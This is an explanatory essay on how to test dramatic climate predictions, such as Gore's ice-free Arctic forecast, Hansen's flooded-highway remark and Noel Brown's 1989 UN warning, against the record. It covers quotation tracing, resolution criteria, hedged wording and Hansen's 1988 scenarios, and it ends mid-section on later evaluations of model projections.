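# How to judge dramatic public predictions against the record

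## What a dated prediction can be tested for

A dated prediction is a public claim that something will happen, or might happen, by a stated time. Climate debate has produced many, including predictions of ice-free Arctic summers, submerged islands and, from the other side, imminent global cooling. Once the date passes, anyone can compare the claim with measurements. People then tend to draw conclusions about a whole science, or about the speaker's honesty, that go well beyond what the comparison can support.

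The best-known case is a prediction that Al Gore, the former US vice president, cited at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen on 14 December 2009. He said that some models gave a 75 per cent chance that the north polar ice cap could be completely ice-free in some summer months within five to seven years (Putterman, 2021, *Fact-checking claims that Al Gore said all Arctic ice will be gone*). The ice is still there, and critics have quoted the prediction ever since. A columnist in the Washington Examiner's *An Inconvenient Truth at 20* (2026) lists an ice cap gone by the summer of 2014 among several failed predictions and concludes that the "alarmist industry" was "always a hoax". Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Donald Trump, argues similarly in *Al Gore's Inconvenient Lies* (2026), moving from missed predictions to Gore's "faulty forecasting record" and then to a climate "racket".

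Arguments of this kind mix three questions: whether the claim was right, whether the person who made it is a reliable forecaster, and whether the long-run trend is real. Each question needs its own evidence, and in Gore's case the answers differ.

### One claim, three answers

The seven years in Gore's prediction ran from December 2009 to December 2016. The Arctic is usually considered practically ice-free when its September sea ice extent falls below 1 million square kilometres, according to *Sea ice briefs* from the Met Office, the UK's weather service. Extent is the area of ocean in which at least 15 per cent of the surface is ice. The Met Office's *Arctic and Antarctic end-of-season report* (2025) says that no September since 2007 has gone below 3.99 million, which is so far above the threshold that the exact definition of ice-free doesn't affect the result. But Gore's figure of 75 per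 cent allowed a one in four chance that the ice would remain, so a single miss counts against the figure without refuting it.

One claim reveals little about whether Gore is a reliable forecaster, because reliability depends on how often his predictions come true. The same applies to professional sea ice forecasters. Every summer, research groups around the world predict the coming September's sea ice extent. In 2024 the outcome was close to the median prediction, according to the Met Office's *Arctic and Antarctic end-of-season report* (2024). In 2025 it was near the top of the main body of predictions, so most groups had guessed too low. Neither year's result is enough to judge the field's skill. Gore's other statements make his reliability harder to judge. In the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, as Putterman notes, Gore cited studies that put the loss of summer ice 50 to 70 years away,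 and nobody can check that prediction until the 2050s at the earliest.

Moore's claim that the errors of Gore and like-minded groups "are always in the same direction" is a better argument than the single miss. Consistent error in one direction would be a real fault in a forecaster, and checking many predictions is the right way to look for it. But Moore's list comes from what the column itself calls the "scary and often-quoted conclusions" of one book, and a list of the scariest claims will lean one way whatever the rest of the record looks like.

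The trend in summer sea ice can be measured without reference to Gore's opinion. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) has a satellite record going back to 1979. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reports that the 20 lowest annual minimums in that record all occurred in the last 20 years. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, calculates that the typical minimum is now 34 per cent below the average of the early 1980s. Even Moore concedes in his column that summer ice "has declined substantially".

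So the claim failed, the decline is real, and this evidence doesn't settle whether the forecaster is reliable. A reader can make the same mistake in Gore's favour. In ABC News' *'Scientists were dead right'* (2026), an interview for the film's twentieth anniversary, Gore says that scientists have been right about climate change all along. That may well be true of the warming, but it doesn't make the prediction of five to seven years correct.

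### Forecasts, conditional projections and warnings

Much of the confusion starts with the kind of statement somebody made. A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or has a given chance of happening, by a given date, such as "Arctic sea ice extent in September will fall below 1 million square kilometres at least once before 2040." A conditional projection is a statement of what would happen if some condition held, such as "If greenhouse gas emissions keep rising, September extent will fall below 1 million square kilometres before 2050." A warning is a statement that something bad could happen, as in "We could lose the Arctic's summer ice within a generation unless governments act." It is meant to prompt action, and the speaker may not think the outcome likely.

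On 1 January 2040, we will know whether the forecast was right. The projection can be properly tested only if emissions keep rising. If they fall and the ice survives, we won't learn whether the projection was sound. The warning is very hard to prove wrong, because something that could happen may never happen. We can still ask whether the speaker had decent grounds for thinking the outcome possible, and whether the tone matched those grounds.

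RCP 8.5 is a scenario of very high emissions that climate scientists have used as a worst case. Many projections are conditional on it, meaning they estimate what would happen if emissions were that high. The Washington Examiner columnist reports that the UN's climate panel has dropped the scenario as implausible, and mistakenly treats this as another embarrassment for people whose predictions went wrong. If the world is not on that path, the projections are less useful as a guide to the future, but the link they describe between emissions and warming may still be accurate. The criticism does apply to anyone who presented RCP 8.5 results as what was going to happen, because a projection stated without its condition is a forecast and should be judged as one.

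Gore's sentence is partly a warning and partly a forecast. He used the word "could" at a summit meant to get governments to act, which fits a warning, but he also gave a figure of 75 per cent and a period of five to seven years, which fits a forecast. It seems fairer to treat the sentence as a forecast, since most listeners would take a percentage and a period of years that way.

It also matters whether a person produced a forecast (the originator) or repeated it in public (a relay). Gore was a relay for Wieslaw Maslowski, an ice modeller associated with the US Naval Postgraduate School, who objected a day later that he would never put so exact a number on the likelihood. An originator is responsible for the method, while a relay is responsible for repeating the forecast accurately and for choosing whom to repeat. Somebody can quote an estimate word for word and still mislead by picking the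 most extreme one available. The fact-checkers at Snopes fault Gore on both counts, for handling details loosely and for reading aggressive estimates selectively.

### What a test needs

A forecast becomes testable when it has a resolution criterion: the measurement, threshold and date that settle whether it came true. For example, the Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic & Antarctic sea ice* (August 2026) forecast that the average extent for September 2026, in a named satellite index, was very likely to fall between 3.99 and 5.68 million square kilometres. The only ambiguous term is "very likely", which could mean 90 per cent or 95. Naming the index matters because two satellite indices of the same ocean can disagree. One ranks September 2025 as the 13th lowest on record and the other as the 11th lowest. Such a difference is trivial when testing a claim that the ice will vanish, but it can decide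 the result for a claim about a record or a ranking.

The horizon is the time between a prediction and the date it is about. A short horizon does not always make prediction easy, as sea ice shows. The Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice* (2026) from June explains that ice extent in early June has no significant correlation with the September minimum, because summer weather has such a large effect, and that statistical predictions only gain some skill by mid-July. Three months is therefore too far ahead to predict a precise figure. Yet the same briefing called it highly likely that September extent would fall within the range of the years since 2007, well below the 1981–2010 average. This broader prediction relied on decades of accumulated ice loss, so it did not require forecasting one summer's weather.

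A baseline forecast is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the past trend continues", that a forecaster should beat. Someone who predicted every spring that the coming September would have less ice than any September before 2007 would have been right every year for nearly two decades without showing any skill, because the rule "much like recent years" gives the same answer. The Met Office's August briefing includes two rules that could serve as baselines. Applying the melt rates of past summers to the extent in early August gave 3.98 to 5.45 million square kilometres for September 2026, and a statistical link between late July and September gave 4.05 to 5.39 million. A correct forecast from an elaborate model of ice and ocean is weak evidence of skill unless it improves on those ranges. Gore's claim was much further from what happened than the simple rule that the next few summers would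 look like the last few.

### A steady decline with flat decades in it

Judging the trend also requires distinguishing the forced trend from internal variability. The forced trend is the part of a long-run change due to a lasting cause, such as greenhouse gases. Internal variability is the fluctuation the climate produces by itself, for instance through shifting winds and ocean currents. It can speed up or hide a forced trend for years, and instruments record only the sum of the two.

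An invented series shows what follows from that. Its underlying trend starts at 100 and falls by exactly 1 unit every year, without pause. Each year's value also includes random noise, independent of every other year's. The noise has a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6, so about two years in three land within 6 units of the trend. The value in year *t* is 100 − *t* plus noise.

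If we fit a straight line to *n* years of data, the standard error of its slope, meaning the typical distance between the fitted slope and the true one, is 6 divided by the square root of *n*(*n*² − 1)/12. For any ten-year stretch, this is 0.66 units a year. The true slope of −1 is therefore only about one and a half standard errors below zero, so the fitted line will be flat or rising in 6.5 per cent of cases. Forty years of data contain 31 overlapping ten-year stretches, and on average two of them will show no decline.

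| Length of stretch | Standard error of the slope (units a year) | Chance that the fitted line shows no decline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.90 | 30 per cent |
| 10 years | 0.66 | 6.5 per cent |
| 15 years | 0.36 | 0.3 per cent |
| 20 years | 0.23 | 0.001 per cent |

Comparing two single years is even worse. Despite the steady fall, a year picked at random has a 12 per cent chance of being lower than the year a decade later. If the critic starts from an unusually low year, 12 units below the trend line, the chance rises to 63 per cent. Walt Meier, an ice scientist at NSIDC, said in a statement that the news site YubaNet carried in 2026 that one or two low years do not necessarily mean much by themselves.

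Real internal variability is more troublesome than this, because neighbouring years resemble each other. A slow change in ocean currents may push the ice the same way for a decade or longer. We can show the effect by replacing the random noise with a smooth wave that rises and falls 8 units either side of the line, repeats every 40 years and drops fastest around year 25. Between years 20 and 30 the quantity falls from about 86 to 64, at more than twice the underlying rate. An observer in year 30 who extends that decade in a straight line will predict zero by about year 60. But the wave then turns, so the quantity rises slightly from 54 to 56 between years 40 and 50, and is still near 46 in year 60. A critic who looked at the flat decade in year 50 and declared the decline over would have been just as wrong as the observer, because both mistook the wave for the trend.

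The Arctic sea ice predictions of the late 2000s went wrong in much the same way as the observer with the ruler. Gavin (2025), in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, attributes the errors to people "giving too much weight to the wiggles". The critic's part of the story also has a parallel, because the annual minimum has shown no significant trend since 2007.

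"Internal variability" can't, or at least shouldn't, excuse every result. Anyone who explains a flat stretch as noise should estimate how large and how slow the noise is, and that estimate limits how long a flat stretch noise can explain. In the purely random series, 20 flat years would be overwhelming evidence against a decline of 1 unit a year. With slow waves, the flat stretch would have to be longer to be as conclusive, and how much longer depends on the evidence about the waves.

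### The order of work

The best first step in checking a claim like Gore's is to establish the exact words, because retellings change dates, leave out probabilities and name the wrong speaker. The checker then turns those words into a test, ideally before looking at the data, because someone who already knows the outcome can usually find a reading of "ice-free" or "could" that gives the verdict they wanted. The last step, comparing the test with measurements, is often the quickest.

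The checker should establish that result before asking what it implies about the long-run trend. It may imply very little if the prediction covers a short period and the quantity is noisy. The checker should also find out why the prediction is remembered, since people rarely circulate dull forecasts that came true. Judging the forecaster comes last because it takes the most evidence. A fair verdict on Gore, Maslowski or someone who expected the ice to recover requires listing their predictions without regard to how they turned out, then scoring the whole list.

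## Finding out what was actually predicted

Most people meet an old prediction in a list or a social media post, several retellings away from the person who made it. Maslowski's ice prediction reached Copenhagen through a single relay, Gore, but older claims have usually been through more hands. Tracing one back takes six steps:

1. Find the earliest record. A recording, or a report written at the time, is better evidence than a memory published years later.
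2. Separate the speaker's own words from the headline and from the reporter's paraphrase.
3. Identify the originator and every relay. Count the interviewer too, because a date may come from the question and not from the answer.
4. Note every condition, and check which part of the sentence each date belongs to.
5. Look for corrections, and read exactly what they correct.
6. List the due dates that later retellings assign. If the dates disagree, somebody has changed the claim.

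The retellings come last because anyone who starts with them expects the original to have a particular meaning and tends to find it there. Two remarks from the late 1980s about rising seas show how much tracing a prediction to its source can change our understanding of it.

### Hansen and the West Side Highway

James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, testified to Congress about the greenhouse effect in June 1988. At about that time, the journalist Bob Reiss looked down on Broadway with Hansen from an office window in New York and asked what would look different in the future. Hansen replied that there would be more traffic, because the West Side Highway, which runs along the Hudson River, would be under water. Critics have presented this as a failed prediction since at least 2009.

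Nobody seems to have produced a recording or a report from the time. The earliest public records are two differing accounts that Reiss gave in 2001. One is in the book *The Coming Storm*. ClimateHawk (2011) says in *Examining Hansen's prediction about the West Side Highway*, a post on the website Skeptical Science, that Reiss worked from notes for the book. Fabius Maximus quotes the passage in *Looking into the past for guidance about warnings of future climate apocalypses* (2010), a blog post critical of Hansen. In the passage, the reporter asks whether anything would look different "by 2030" if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere "really doubled". Hansen's answer includes the flooded highway and Dutch engineers coming to build dikes.

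The other account is Salon's *Stormy weather* (2001), an interview about the book. In it, Reiss recalled asking about "20 years" and did not mention carbon dioxide doubling. When the interviewer asked when all this would happen, Reiss answered, "Within 20 or 30 years."

Hansen came up with the flooded road, but Reiss supplied the date in both accounts, and in the book he also supplied the doubling. If the book is right, Hansen made a casual, conditional projection in reply to a journalist's hypothetical question.

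Reiss and Hansen both commented on the discrepancy in early 2011, in messages that ClimateHawk published. Reiss wrote that the book was correct and that, in the phone interview with Salon, "I was off in years." Hansen recalled being asked to speculate about New York in 40 years' time, "assuming CO2 doubled in amount". Reiss admitted an error only in the number of years, but the CO2 condition should be restored too, because it had been in the book he vouched for since 2001.

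The book came out eight years before the best-known attack on the remark, which also counters some critics' suspicion that Hansen added the condition afterwards to escape a failure. The critics are right that no public record from 1988 confirms the condition, so the case for it rests on Reiss's notes and two people's memories.

### How one remark acquired five due dates

The attack came from Anthony Watts, who runs Watts Up With That, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science. A copy of the post survives in *Dr. James Hansen's Failed Prediction* (2009). Watts took the 20 years from Salon, found a Google Earth image of the highway dated 12 May 2008, and pointed out that the road was dry. This was a reasonable check, given what Salon had printed. His claim that Hansen had "reaffirmed his predictions again in 2001" is weaker. Reiss did tell Salon that Hansen wouldn't change anything. But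 Reiss had not yet misquoted Hansen when Hansen told him this, so Hansen can only have been standing by what he had actually said.

Later retellings vary a good deal.

| Account | Period or date given | Road under water by | Mentions doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiss's book (2001) | "by 2030" | 2030 | yes |
| Salon (2001) | 20 years, then "20 or 30" | 2008 to 2019 | no |
| Watts's post (2009) | 20 years | 2008 | no |
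| Reiss and Hansen (2011) | 40 years | 2028 | yes |
| Blog post (2012) | 40 years | 2028 | no |
| Blog post (2017) | 20 to 30 years | 2018 | no |

The 2012 entry, *The West Side Highway will be under water by 2028* (2012), keeps the Salon quotation but changes 20 years to 40 and omits the doubling, so it combines the wording of one account with the date of the other. Fabius Maximus' *Checking up on past forecasts about climate change* (2013) has a similar hybrid, but marks the inserted "2030" with curly brackets. The 2017 entry is *Climate Scientists Move Global Meltdown from 2018 to 2168* (2017). The Daily Caller News Foundation hedges with "20 or 40 years".

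Other critics count 30 years from 1989 and arrive at 2019. In September of that year, Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and the writer Steven Milloy published a list of failed environmental predictions. They wrote that none of the apocalyptic ones "with due dates as of today" had come true (The Washington Times, 2019), but that count depends on who assigned the due dates.

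Watts accepted the correction at first. A reader's comment under ClimateHawk's post quotes a March 2011 update in which Watts was "happy to make the correction for Dr. Hansen". But years later, in *Meteorologist Exposes How Media Is Hyping NOAA's 'Computer-Modeled' Sea Level Scare*, Watts accuses Reiss of "moving the goalposts" by 20 years and gives the due date as 2028, again without mentioning carbon dioxide. The same article attributes the Salon passage to an interview Hansen gave to Salon. Hansen gave no such interview, since the speaker in the passage describes meeting "Jim Hansen".

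### Is the corrected version any better?

The critics' best reply is that the remark is hard to believe even with 40 years and doubled carbon dioxide. A reader sympathetic to Hansen made the same complaint in the first comment under ClimateHawk's post, writing that the corrected version "still sounds implausible".

Dave Burton, a critic commenting on Skeptical Science in 2023, calculated how fast carbon dioxide would have had to rise to double by 2028. In 1988 it stood at just under 352 parts per million and was rising by 1.63 parts per million a year. Reaching 570 by 2028 would have required an average rise of 5.45 a year. Under the usual definition of a doubling, from a pre-industrial 280 to 560, the required rise would still have been 5.2. The actual rise in the decade before Burton wrote was 2.45 a year. The sea at the Battery, on Manhattan's southern tip, had risen by about 6.7 inches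 (17 centimetres), and Burton puts the highway about ten feet (3 metres) above mean sea level.

Burton is right about 2028. The carbon dioxide concentration Burton gives for 2023, 420 parts per million, is exactly halfway to the doubled level of 560. If it rose by 2.45 parts per million a year, it would now be about 427 and would not reach 560 until around 2080. The sea will not reach the predicted level by 2028 either. It rose by 4.4 millimetres a year at the Battery between 2000 and 2022, according to a report quoted in The Broadsheet's *NASA Team Cites Rising Waters and Falling Ground Levels Downtown*, and at that rate it will rise about another centimetre by the end of 2028.

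Whether a dry road in 2028 counts as a miss depends on how we read the condition. A commenter under ClimateHawk's post set out three readings. The first is 40 years whatever carbon dioxide does, and on that reading the claim will fail in 2028. The second is 40 years provided carbon dioxide has doubled by then, which it won't have, so the projection will go untested. The third is 40 years after carbon dioxide has doubled, which nobody can check until the next century. The wording in Reiss's book, "by 2030" and "really doubled", best fits the second.

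So the critics who call the remark a failed forecast are probably wrong, but it was still a poor answer. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, in 1990 projected a sea level rise of 0.66 metres by 2100 under high emissions, with a range of 0.31 to 1.1 metres, according to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019). A one-metre rise may be enough to reach some parts of the highway, as another of ClimateHawk's commenters suggested, but few scientists would have expected that much by 2030, with or without a doubling.

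Some of Hansen's defenders claim instead that the prediction came true 16 years early, in October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy's storm surge flooded the highway. Reiss's Salon account does mention high winds and taped windows, which suggests a storm. But Reiss had asked what the view would look like, and a road that floods for one night doesn't fit that question well. Nor would anyone bring in Dutch engineers to build dikes against a sea that had already receded. The defenders chose the reading that suited them after they knew the outcome, which is what they accuse the critics of doing.

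The temperature scenarios Hansen published in 1988 are a better test of his forecasting than a remark at a window.

### Noel Brown and the year 2000

The second case is much better documented. *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked* (Spielmann, 1989) is an Associated Press (AP) story based on an interview with Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). It is dated 29 June 1989, a day after the interview. According to its first sentence, rising seas could wipe entire nations "off the face of the Earth" if the world did not reverse the global warming trend "by the year 2000".

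Some people take this to mean that the nations would be gone by 2000. Others take 2000 as the deadline for reversing the warming, and think the nations would flood at some later, unstated time if governments missed it. The grammar supports the second reading, because the date modifies "reversed", not "wiped". Snopes also reads it that way, and blames the AP's imprecise reporting for some of the confusion.

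A retelling can keep a prediction's deadline but change its claim. The Western Journal's *Flashback to 1989* says Brown predicted that doomsday "would befall humanity" if nobody addressed global warming by 2000. The AP had written "could", and was referring to nations threatened by the sea rather than all of humanity.

The famous first sentence isn't in quotation marks, and neither is the line that governments had a "10-year window of opportunity" to solve the greenhouse effect before it went "beyond human control". Both are the reporter's paraphrase. Brown's own words about the ten years, which Rauch (2020) repeats in an article for The Auto Channel, are milder: "we have an opportunity to start the stabilizing process", which is much less than solving or reversing the problem. Brown also said that even the most conservative scientists thought it too late to prevent some change. It would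 be odd for the same person to demand a full reversal within eleven years, so the bluntness of the opening may be partly Spielmann's.

Rauch's article also presents a paraphrase as a quotation. The AP put only "eco-refugees" in quotation marks in its sentence about coastal flooding and crop failures driving people from their homes. Rauch puts the whole sentence in quotation marks and attributes it to Brown.

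### The papers behind the story

The AP story cited a joint study by UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its figures on flooding. Snopes matched the figures to papers that the two agencies published in May 1990, after a conference in Miami the previous winter. The papers estimate what a given rise in sea level would do. A one-metre rise could flood 15 per cent of Bangladesh, close to the "one-sixth" in the AP story. A two-metre rise could flood Dhaka, the capital, and more than half of the populated islands of the Maldives.

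None of the papers predicts this by 2000 or mentions a ten-year window. Brown therefore passed on existing flood estimates but, as far as anyone has shown, came up with the deadline himself. Snopes asked UNEP where the deadline came from but had no explanation to report when the article appeared.

Snopes nevertheless rated the claim "Correct Attribution", on the grounds that a senior UN official did make those statements to the AP. The rating covers only who said it, but a reader who sees the word "Correct" alone could easily think that the statement was true, or that the UN expected countries to be under water by the end of the century. The rating is also slightly generous, because the sentence in question is Spielmann's summary of what Brown said.

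If 2000 was a deadline, Brown did not predict that nations would vanish by then, but the deadline itself is still open to question. The world did not reverse the warming by 2000, so if the paraphrase is accurate and Brown was right, the greenhouse effect has been beyond human control for a quarter of a century. The papers offered no support for that. The IPCC's projections for 2100 don't fit it either, since they depend on how much greenhouse gas people go on emitting, which would hardly matter if the warming were already beyond control. Brown's milder wording is easier to defend, because saying that there were ten years to start stabilising the climate need not imply that it would be too late afterwards.

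The remark about the Maldives has a fault too. The AP story has Brown saying that a rise of up to three feet, about 0.9 metres, would be "enough to cover the Maldives and other flat island nations". The agencies' papers needed two metres to flood just over half of the country's populated islands. As for the three feet, the story gave no date for it, and the figure was inside the IPCC's 1990 range for 2100, though near the top. (The Maldives also feature in a separate prediction from 1988, which did come with a date.)

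### What a fair quotation contains

A fair quotation identifies the speaker and the person who recorded the words, and says when. It keeps paraphrase out of quotation marks. It includes the question, if the answer depends on it, along with any condition and the date, attached to whatever the date was about. It leaves "could" as "could", and it mentions any correction that changes the meaning. For Hansen's remark, that comes to something like this:

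In about 1988 the journalist Bob Reiss asked James Hansen what the view from a New York office would look like by about 2030 if carbon dioxide doubled. According to Reiss's 2001 book, Hansen said the West Side Highway would be under water. Reiss told Salon the same year that the period was 20 or 30 years, but later said that figure was a mistake.

And for Brown's:

In June 1989 the Associated Press reported that Noel Brown, a UN environment official, had said rising seas could destroy entire nations unless the world reversed global warming by 2000. The report gave no date for the destruction. In Brown's own words, the next ten years were "an opportunity to start the stabilizing process".

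Both statements are too long for a list of failed predictions, but most of the detail can be cut without much harm. "By about 2030 if carbon dioxide doubled" and "could eventually disappear unless warming is reversed by 2000" each fit on one line.

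## Turning the words into a test that can be failed

An accurate quotation can still be impossible to check. "The Arctic could be ice-free by 2035" names a place and a year, yet two honest people could look at the same satellite data in 2036 and disagree about whether it came true. To avoid that, they would have to agree on six things in advance:

1. The quantity, such as the extent, area or volume of the ice.
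2. The data source, such as a named satellite index.
3. The threshold that counts as a hit.
4. The date or window, including whether one day is enough or only a monthly average will do.
5. The probability.
6. Any condition, such as a given path of emissions.

The first four make up the resolution criterion. The other two determine how much a hit or a miss tells us.

Anyone checking an old prediction usually knows the outcome already, so the safest course is to use the speaker's own definition, or if there isn't one, the usual definition in the field at the time, and see whether other plausible definitions change the verdict. The choice of definition made no difference to the verdict on Gore's prediction, but it may well matter for predictions about the 2030s.

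### What counts as ice-free

*Projections of an ice-free Arctic Ocean* (Jahn, Holland and Kay, 2024) reports that early studies usually took "ice-free" to mean no ice at all. But the thickest ice, north of Greenland and the Canadian islands, lasts for more than a decade after the rest of the ocean has cleared in September. Researchers therefore settled on a threshold of 1 million square kilometres, which is less than 20 per cent of the usual summer minimum in the 1980s. That comparison comes from a CU Boulder press release, *The Arctic could become 'ice-free' within a decade* (2024), which misstates the threshold in one sentence as 1 square kilometre.

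Some researchers apply the threshold to extent and others to area. If ice covers 40 per cent of a 100-square-kilometre patch of sea, the patch adds 100 square kilometres to the extent but only 40 to the area. Area therefore drops below 1 million first. There is also a choice between a single day and the September average, and between the first ice-free September and the point at which such Septembers become normal. Climate models show how far each choice moves the date:

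| Choice | Effect on the projected date |
|---|---|
| No ice at all, instead of under 1 million square kilometres | more than a decade later |
| Area instead of extent | 8 years earlier on average (range 0 to 47) |
| One day instead of the September average | 4 years earlier on average (up to 18) |
| Regularly instead of once | a few years later with very high emissions, about 15 with low emissions |

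Volume also depends on thickness. If the area and average thickness both halve, the volume falls by three quarters, so a line drawn through volume data can reach zero much sooner than one drawn through area data. Gavin points out that the most dramatic predictions extrapolated volume and thickness, and that extrapolating extent or area would have given vastly different dates. A volume forecast also needs its own threshold, since 1 million square kilometres is a measure of surface.

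Suppose the area of Arctic sea ice dips to 0.9 million square kilometres for a week in 2034, while the average September extent is 1.8 million. Newspapers would announce the first ice-free Arctic, and a critic could truthfully reply that September's extent was nearly double the threshold of 1 million. A forecast that avoids this argument might read: "There is a 30 per cent probability that NSIDC's average September extent will be below 1 million square kilometres in at least one year up to and including 2035."

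The probability also depends on the length of time considered. In *The Trajectory Towards a Seasonally Ice-Free Arctic Ocean*, Notz and Stroeve (2018) calculated that future carbon dioxide emissions must stay below 500 billion tonnes to keep the chance of a largely ice-free summer under 5 per cent "in a given year". The claim is well made because it gives both a condition and a probability, but a hasty reader could take it to mean a 5 per cent chance of such a summer ever occurring. If the chance were 5 per cent every year, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such summer in 20 years would be 64 per cent. It would be somewhat lower in practice, because neighbouring years resemble each other.

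### The trouble with "could" and "as little as"

In December 2007, two years before Copenhagen, Gore said in his Nobel Peace Prize speech that, according to a new study, the summer ice could be gone "in as little as 7 years". Gavin calls this truthful reporting. But as a forecast it has almost no content, because "as little as 7 years" gives only the early end of a range. Taken literally, it would have been wrong only if the ice had vanished sooner, so ice remaining in 2014 doesn't contradict it. The Copenhagen sentence, with its 75 per cent, was much easier to test.

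Few listeners take such phrases literally. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, asked people to write natural sentences about a set of laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. The participants typically wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, the maximum. Yet people who read statements about what can happen thought the outcome probable. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the same pattern in five experiments on global warming, rising seas and related topics, in Norwegian and English, and also for "could", "may" and "possible". So a speaker can use "could" for the most extreme outcome on the graph, and the audience will think it has a serious chance of happening.

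Predicting extreme values seems to be a habit of ordinary language, not of activists in particular. In four experiments, Juanchich and Sirota (*How much will the sea level rise?*, 2017) gave participants a range of projected sea level rises and asked them to complete a prediction. Fifty-nine per cent chose an extreme value, and participants' beliefs about climate change did not predict who did so.

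*The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030* (Heuzé and Jahn, 2024) is a recent title that shows the problem. Heuzé and Jahn examined 366 simulations from 11 climate models. In nine of them, the first ice-free day came within three to six years of conditions like those of 2023. That is 2.5 per cent of the simulations, or about 3.5 per cent if each model counts equally. They write that they "are not suggesting that ice-free conditions will be reached this quickly". Smithsonian magazine still put "as early as 2027" in its headline, although the article explained that most models put the day nine to 20 years away.

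If a claim gives no probability, we can conclude only that the speaker thought the outcome possible. A checker who fills in the number afterwards will be tempted to choose 90 per cent for an opponent and 5 per cent for a friend. The checker would do better to look for a figure that the speaker gave elsewhere at about the same time, and to leave the claim unscored if there isn't one. An unqualified "will" is different, because it claims something close to certainty. Someone who said that the ice will be gone by 2013 can't say in 2014 that they meant only that it might be.

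### What readers hear in "very likely"

The IPCC tries to solve this problem by giving its words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for instance, means a probability above 90 per cent. To find out whether readers understand the words that way, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group had no guidance, and another could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term in the text. The medians were as follows:

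| Term | IPCC's definition | Without figures in the text | With figures in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Printing the figures in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges only from 53 to 41 per cent.

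The result for "very unlikely" may exaggerate the confusion. One of the three sentences that used the term said it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and anyone who missed the "not" would have given much too high a probability. But the general pattern is well supported. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, in which people in all 25 samples placed the IPCC's terms closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, that readers may have let their own views of the events influence their estimates.

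Context also changes what a phrase means. People interpret a "slight chance" of rain as a higher probability in London than in Madrid, according to research reviewed in Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003).

When we judge the IPCC's forecasts, we should take "very likely" to mean over 90 per cent, because the IPCC defined it that way in advance. What readers understood by the phrase matters more for judging how well the IPCC informed the public. A politician who says "very likely" has usually published no definition, so the fairest approach is to try a range of probabilities, perhaps 70 to 95 per cent, and see whether the verdict changes.

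### Hansen's three scenarios

Judging a conditional projection also requires checking whether its condition held. Ross McKitrick (2020), an economist and critic of climate models, explains that a model's temperature projection combines how strongly the climate responds to a given forcing (a change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases or other factors) with how fast the forcing grows. That growth depends largely on future emissions, which climate models don't predict.

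The projections that Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 are the best-known example. Scenario A assumed high emissions, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, with the forcing roughly constant after 2000. Scenario B lay between them, and Hansen's team called it "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Gavin (2018), in *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, compared all three with what happened:

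| | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | Forcing compared with the best estimate of what occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33°C | almost double |
| Scenario B | 0.28°C | 20 to 30 per cent too high |
| Scenario C | 0.16°C | about 40 per cent too low |
| Observed | 0.19 to 0.21°C | |

As a plain forecast, Scenario B was too warm by a third to a half on these figures. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, put the excess at 54 per cent, counting from publication in 1988 rather than from 1984, when Hansen's team ran the simulations. The difference between these estimates shows why the window and the data source need to be settled first.

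The second step is to correct for the forcing. Gavin lowers Scenario B's trend by 20 to 30 per cent and gets 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, almost exactly the observed trend. Hausfather and colleagues, however, found that Scenario B's forcing grew 27 per cent too fast, and dividing 1.54 by 1.27 still leaves the projection about 21 per cent too warm. That gap is within the statistical uncertainty, but the model was probably somewhat too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2°C in the long run for doubled carbon dioxide, and Gavin suggests that 3.6°C would probably have matched better.

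The correction also prevents people from choosing whichever scenario suits them. According to Gavin, the climatologist Pat Michaels told Congress that Hansen's predictions were wrong by 300 per cent, using a graph from which Michaels had erased Scenarios B and C. A defender of Hansen could likewise cite only Scenario C, whose trend was the closest to the observed one. But Scenario C assumed far too little forcing, so much of the match was luck.

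### Seventeen projections, judged twice

Hausfather and colleagues applied the same two steps to 17 projections. Fourteen came from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from the year it was published to 2017, or to the last year it covered if that came sooner.

The first test compared warming over time, as in any ordinary check of a forecast. The second compared warming per unit of forcing, using this formula:

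implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Forcing is in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is roughly the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The result is the warming, in degrees, that would accompany a steady rise to that doubled level. Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projection and observations included zero.

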